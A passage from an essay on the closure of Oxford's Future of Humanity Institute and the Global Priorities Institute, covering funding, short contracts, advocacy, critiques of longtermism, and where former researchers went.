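FHI had also said it planned to hand topics on. In personal reflections after the closure, Sandberg wrote that organisations and movements naturally give way to one another, as the transhumanism of the 1990s gave way to rationalism and then to effective altruism. A friend of his had suggested that every organisation should close after twenty years and start again only if people still needed it. But Sandberg wrote that FHI closed before its time, and in the Final Report that it could have achieved far more. Ord was more accepting in his farewell speech at the pub, though he allowed that nothing might replace FHI.

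The difficulty with this view is that other institutions are more likely to take up some questions than others. An AI company has an obvious reason to pay for research that makes its products safer, but much less reason to pay a philosopher to ask whether the argument for prioritising existential risk is sound.

The Global Priorities Institute paid for work that questioned longtermist arguments. Its publications include *High Risk, Low Reward*, a 2023 paper by David Thorstad, who was then on its staff. Thorstad argues that people who believe existential risk is very high should, on simple assumptions, place less value on reducing it. Suppose each century we survive is worth *v* and each carries the same extinction risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If the risk is one in five, the future is worth four centuries. Eliminating this century's risk raises that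 to five, and the gain is one century whatever *r* is. To get the astronomical values that longtermists talk about, people who think the risk is high must also assume that it will fall a long way in later centuries and stay low.

GPI's list also includes a working paper by Teruji Thomas, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, which criticises one of FHI's ideas. The field could lose this sort of criticism if most of its researchers worked for companies and campaigning nonprofits. Sandberg wrote that FHI's intellectual failing, if it had one, was probably that its members developed a shared model of the world that needed more constant challenge. He hoped for more organisations like FHI "but not thinking alike", and named five. Only two of them were university centres, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative.

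### What would be hard to rebuild

The Final Report begins its argument for an institute like FHI with how academics get funding. Sandberg writes that funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. He finds it surprising that the institute ever started. A new subject can't easily build a track record until someone funds the first work on it, and James Martin happened to be willing to do so.

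Ordinary funding still affected FHI after Martin's gift. The report quotes an old complaint that FHI lacked unrestricted money and so had to chase academic grants, which obliged it to do less relevant work. That work might then put off potential donors. Although FHI won £13.3 million, it could not spend much of it. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum.

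Sandberg's best example of what loose funding can produce is a programme on future technology that began in 2011. Two of its researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, found a new way to analyse which jobs machines might take over, and estimated that 47 per cent were at risk. Sandberg calls the claim widely cited and widely misunderstood. The project went in a direction its founders did not expect, and the Oxford Martin School later ran further programmes on technology and employment.

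Sandberg advises anyone starting another FHI to find very able researchers, tolerate eccentrics, hold few planning meetings and give little weight to credentials. He also recommends operations staff who are curious about the research and understand its purpose. He says a new institute should shield its researchers from university bureaucracy, but it should also pay attention to university politics and find "friendly local translators and bridgebuilders" who can explain it to the rest of the university. FHI had followed those last two pieces of advice much less well than the rest.

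Sandberg also recommends short renewable contracts. He wrote that they filtered for people who loved the work, as opposed to "careerists". Richard Yetter Chappell immediately objected. He accepted that the contracts were useful for trying out junior researchers, but argued that they also keep out mid-career academics, particularly those with families, who could contribute a great deal but would never give up a tenured post for a temporary one. He added that not everyone who is unwilling to risk their career is a careerist.

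Chappell was right, and his point matters especially for FHI. A tenured philosopher who had spent years on the Faculty's committees would have made an ideal bridgebuilder, but FHI's contracts gave such a person little reason to join. The institute's hiring policy therefore made its political problem harder to solve. Another forum user shared Chappell's unease but suggested that, if short contracts are meant to avoid a university's rules on dismissal, a future institute might do better to set up outside a university and offer reasonable job security.

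One former member of FHI, whom Sandberg quotes anonymously, thought there was no template for rebuilding it outside a university, because it had depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture. An administrator who copied its structure without them would be running a "cargo cult". The same member thought this culture had already spread through the rationalist and effective altruist networks, which would mean it could survive without Oxford.

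But Oxford did help FHI recruit. Bostrom told Ough about a man with a doctorate from Yale Law School who came as an unpaid intern, put paper in the coffee machine, and later took a badly paid administrative job. The mission must have attracted him, but the university's name very likely helped bring people like him to FHI. The senior staff evidently valued the name too, since they were reluctant to leave the university even when the freeze was badly damaging the institute. The proposed "FHI of the West" in Berkeley, California, would have to recruit without that advantage.

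### Advocacy and prestige

The day after FHI closed, a user in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *FHI has shut down yesterday* expressed some sympathy for Oxford. The user wrote that by the end the line between scientific inquiry and "activistic 'research'" at FHI had become quite blurry, and cited a paper proposing a new national institute for biological security in the UK. The user agreed with the proposal but did not think such papers belonged in an academic institution.

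Another user doubted that Oxford would have worried about that paper, which made a policy proposal about biosecurity during a pandemic. Social scientists routinely write papers recommending public policies, many far more controversial. The user found it easier to imagine academics being sceptical of FHI's other topics.

This is a good answer to the charge that policy proposals don't belong in universities. It is less helpful to a philosophy faculty, which has to appoint the people who write them and judge their work. The critic's case is also stronger than that one example suggests. The Final Report states that FHI's approach favoured "a form of advocacy once important insights came about", and that FHI tried to reach policymakers and entrepreneurs as well as academics.

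However, according to Sandberg, the Oxford Martin School under its director Ian Goldin wanted its institutes to explain how their research could change the world, and supported their policy work. FHI therefore answered to a funder that wanted practical influence and a host that gave more weight to journal articles. The "activistic" charge might better support the conclusion that FHI was in the wrong part of the university. Its staff apparently came to think so, since they tried to move it to physics.

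Forum users also argued about whether FHI's influence had been good for Oxford's reputation. One asked why FHI had needed to manage its relationship with the university, since it was bringing Oxford prestige and money. A second user was baffled by this and thought the prestige had gone from Oxford to FHI. A third predicted that people would forget most academic philosophy but might well remember FHI's work. The second user replied that influence was different from prestige, citing Andrew Tate, an online personality with a huge following and no prestige.

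Elon Musk's support made FHI more influential, but a philosophy faculty would gain little from the attention it brought. Musk gave the institute money and publicly praised *Superintelligence*, but Ough writes that his enthusiasm later became a reputational hazard. When FHI closed, the Guardian's headline called Bostrom an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher", and Cherwell noted that Musk considers longtermism a close match for his own philosophy.

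A sceptic in the same discussion thought that supporters' favourite FHI papers made a very short list for nearly two decades of work. The list was probably a selection of highlights, since FHI published far more papers than that in its first two years. But the sceptic's underlying point was reasonable, because a few famous papers by Bostrom might make him a successful public philosopher without obliging a university to support a whole institute indefinitely.

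As a compromise, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that FHI had drawn on Oxford's prestige early on and would later give back more than it had taken. This seems the most plausible account of the exchange, and it would explain why the Faculty was unimpressed. The return would go mainly to the university, perhaps decades later, while the Faculty's office had to deal with FHI's paperwork at once. One benefit was more immediate, since REF 2021 gave a quarter of its marks for impact outside academia and influence on governments could therefore count in a British faculty's favour.

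### The case that the ideas did harm

Émile Torres objects to longtermism itself. According to Ough, Torres and other critics took Bostrom's 1996 email and his 2023 apology as evidence that a hateful form of eugenics motivates longtermism. They can also point to the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom co-founded in 1998, and to FHI's early work, which was largely about human enhancement. The selected papers on FHI's website include a 2014 paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom on selecting embryos for cognitive ability.

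Torres also objects to the arithmetic of "Astronomical Waste", which can make almost any harm to people alive today seem small compared with a slight change in the odds of a vast future. Torres fears that people who accept this reasoning will neglect present suffering, or even justify terrible acts for the sake of a future that may never come.

The longtermists have replies to both arguments. Bostrom repudiated the email, and Oxford accepted that his apology was sincere. Ough traces longtermism to the philosophers Derek Parfit and John Broome as well as to Bostrom, so its origins don't lie wholly in transhumanism. And philosophers still have to ask whether an argument is sound, wherever it comes from.

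On the second point, Ord warns in *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, against thinking that high stakes justify doing whatever it takes. Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in a paper listed by the Global Priorities Institute that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they count only the interests of people alive now. If they are right, much of what longtermists want from governments can be justified without longtermism. That answers Torres's objection on pandemic preparedness, where present and future people have the same interests. It does not settle what a longtermist should do when those interests conflict, which is where Torres's objection is strongest.

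Carla Cremer told Ough that FHI's research may have had an impact, but she thought much of it was poor and might even have made global risk harder to understand and deal with. She thought it was a mistake to divide existential risk into separate categories such as AI, pandemics and climate change, and that researchers should instead study the institutions and incentives that produce all of them. Ough illustrates the idea with factory farming, which makes animal diseases more likely to spread to people. Researchers who treat pandemics as a separate problem may design better protective equipment without addressing the farms.

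FHI usually answered that looking at underlying causes is valid but unlikely to produce immediate results, especially for a small institution. The concern about immediate results is odd from an institute that prided itself on working on questions long before they became fashionable. The point about size is better, since a few dozen researchers could not have reformed agriculture.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, was more generous. He thought FHI's picture of a single powerful AI system breaking free and taking over the world had become outdated, because AI seemed to be developing as many different systems. But he thought it a little harsh to call this a mistake, since the technology barely existed when Bostrom wrote about it. He also praised FHI for backing up its fame with serious research.

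Ough also raises the possibility that *Superintelligence* encouraged people to build advanced AI by describing its power so vividly. Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called the book the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI. Bostrom told Ough that it was too early to tell whether FHI had been good or bad.

### GPI and Oxford after FHI

GPI's experience suggests that Oxford had not turned against the whole subject. GPI belonged to the same Faculty as FHI and had close links to effective altruism. One user in the LessWrong thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* called it the closest thing to FHI left at Oxford. GPI kept recruiting after FHI had to stop, and Ough's book chapter, typeset in June 2025, still described it as a survivor.

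The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025. Its own page gives the date but not the reason or who made the decision. The rest of the page describes a productive seven years in which GPI held 20 academic workshops, its training programme for economists sent people on to departments including Stanford, Chicago and MIT, and its philosophers published in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and other leading journals. This work was much closer to what the Faculty was supposed to value than FHI's output had been.

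The Faculty lost both FHI and GPI within sixteen months. This weakens the idea that FHI would have been safe if it had behaved more like GPI. It does not show that Oxford was hostile to the research, because GPI might have closed for different reasons. Funding for this kind of work had become harder to find, and an institute that relies on donors can close without any dispute with its university.

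Oxford had meanwhile shown that it still wanted the Faculty to study large questions about AI. Within four months of closing FHI, it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab there, promising big-picture thinking about how AI could help people flourish. Ough assumes that Oxford meant the lab to replace FHI, and remarks drily that it would have an entirely new staff and pay much more respect to classical philosophy. The two subjects overlap only partly, because a lab about living well with AI need not study human extinction.

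Most of FHI's best-known researchers stayed in the field, but many left universities. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a start-up that is trying to make AI fundamentally safe. Eric Drexler continued to work on AI governance and strategy. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, an independent institute in Stockholm, where Ough expected him to have much the same freedom as before. Bostrom's new organisation, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, was registered as a company in August 2023, eight months before FHI closed.

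In November 2024 Ough reported that Ord was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, so at least one of FHI's philosophers had found another position at the same university. By 2025 Ord was also involved with Forethought, a nonprofit in Oxford that studies the transition to highly advanced AI and has no affiliation with the university. *Toby Ord* (Foresight Institute) lists him as a research affiliate at Forethought. Moorhouse also joined Forethought, as did William MacAskill, formerly of GPI.

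Philosophers can still pursue these questions from ordinary university posts, and many of the papers on GPI's list were by people who did not work there. The London School of Economics has announced a Global Priorities Research Group for philosophical research on how individuals and institutions should allocate their resources. That is close to GPI's old subject, and a philosopher could work on it without sharing FHI's interest in the far future.
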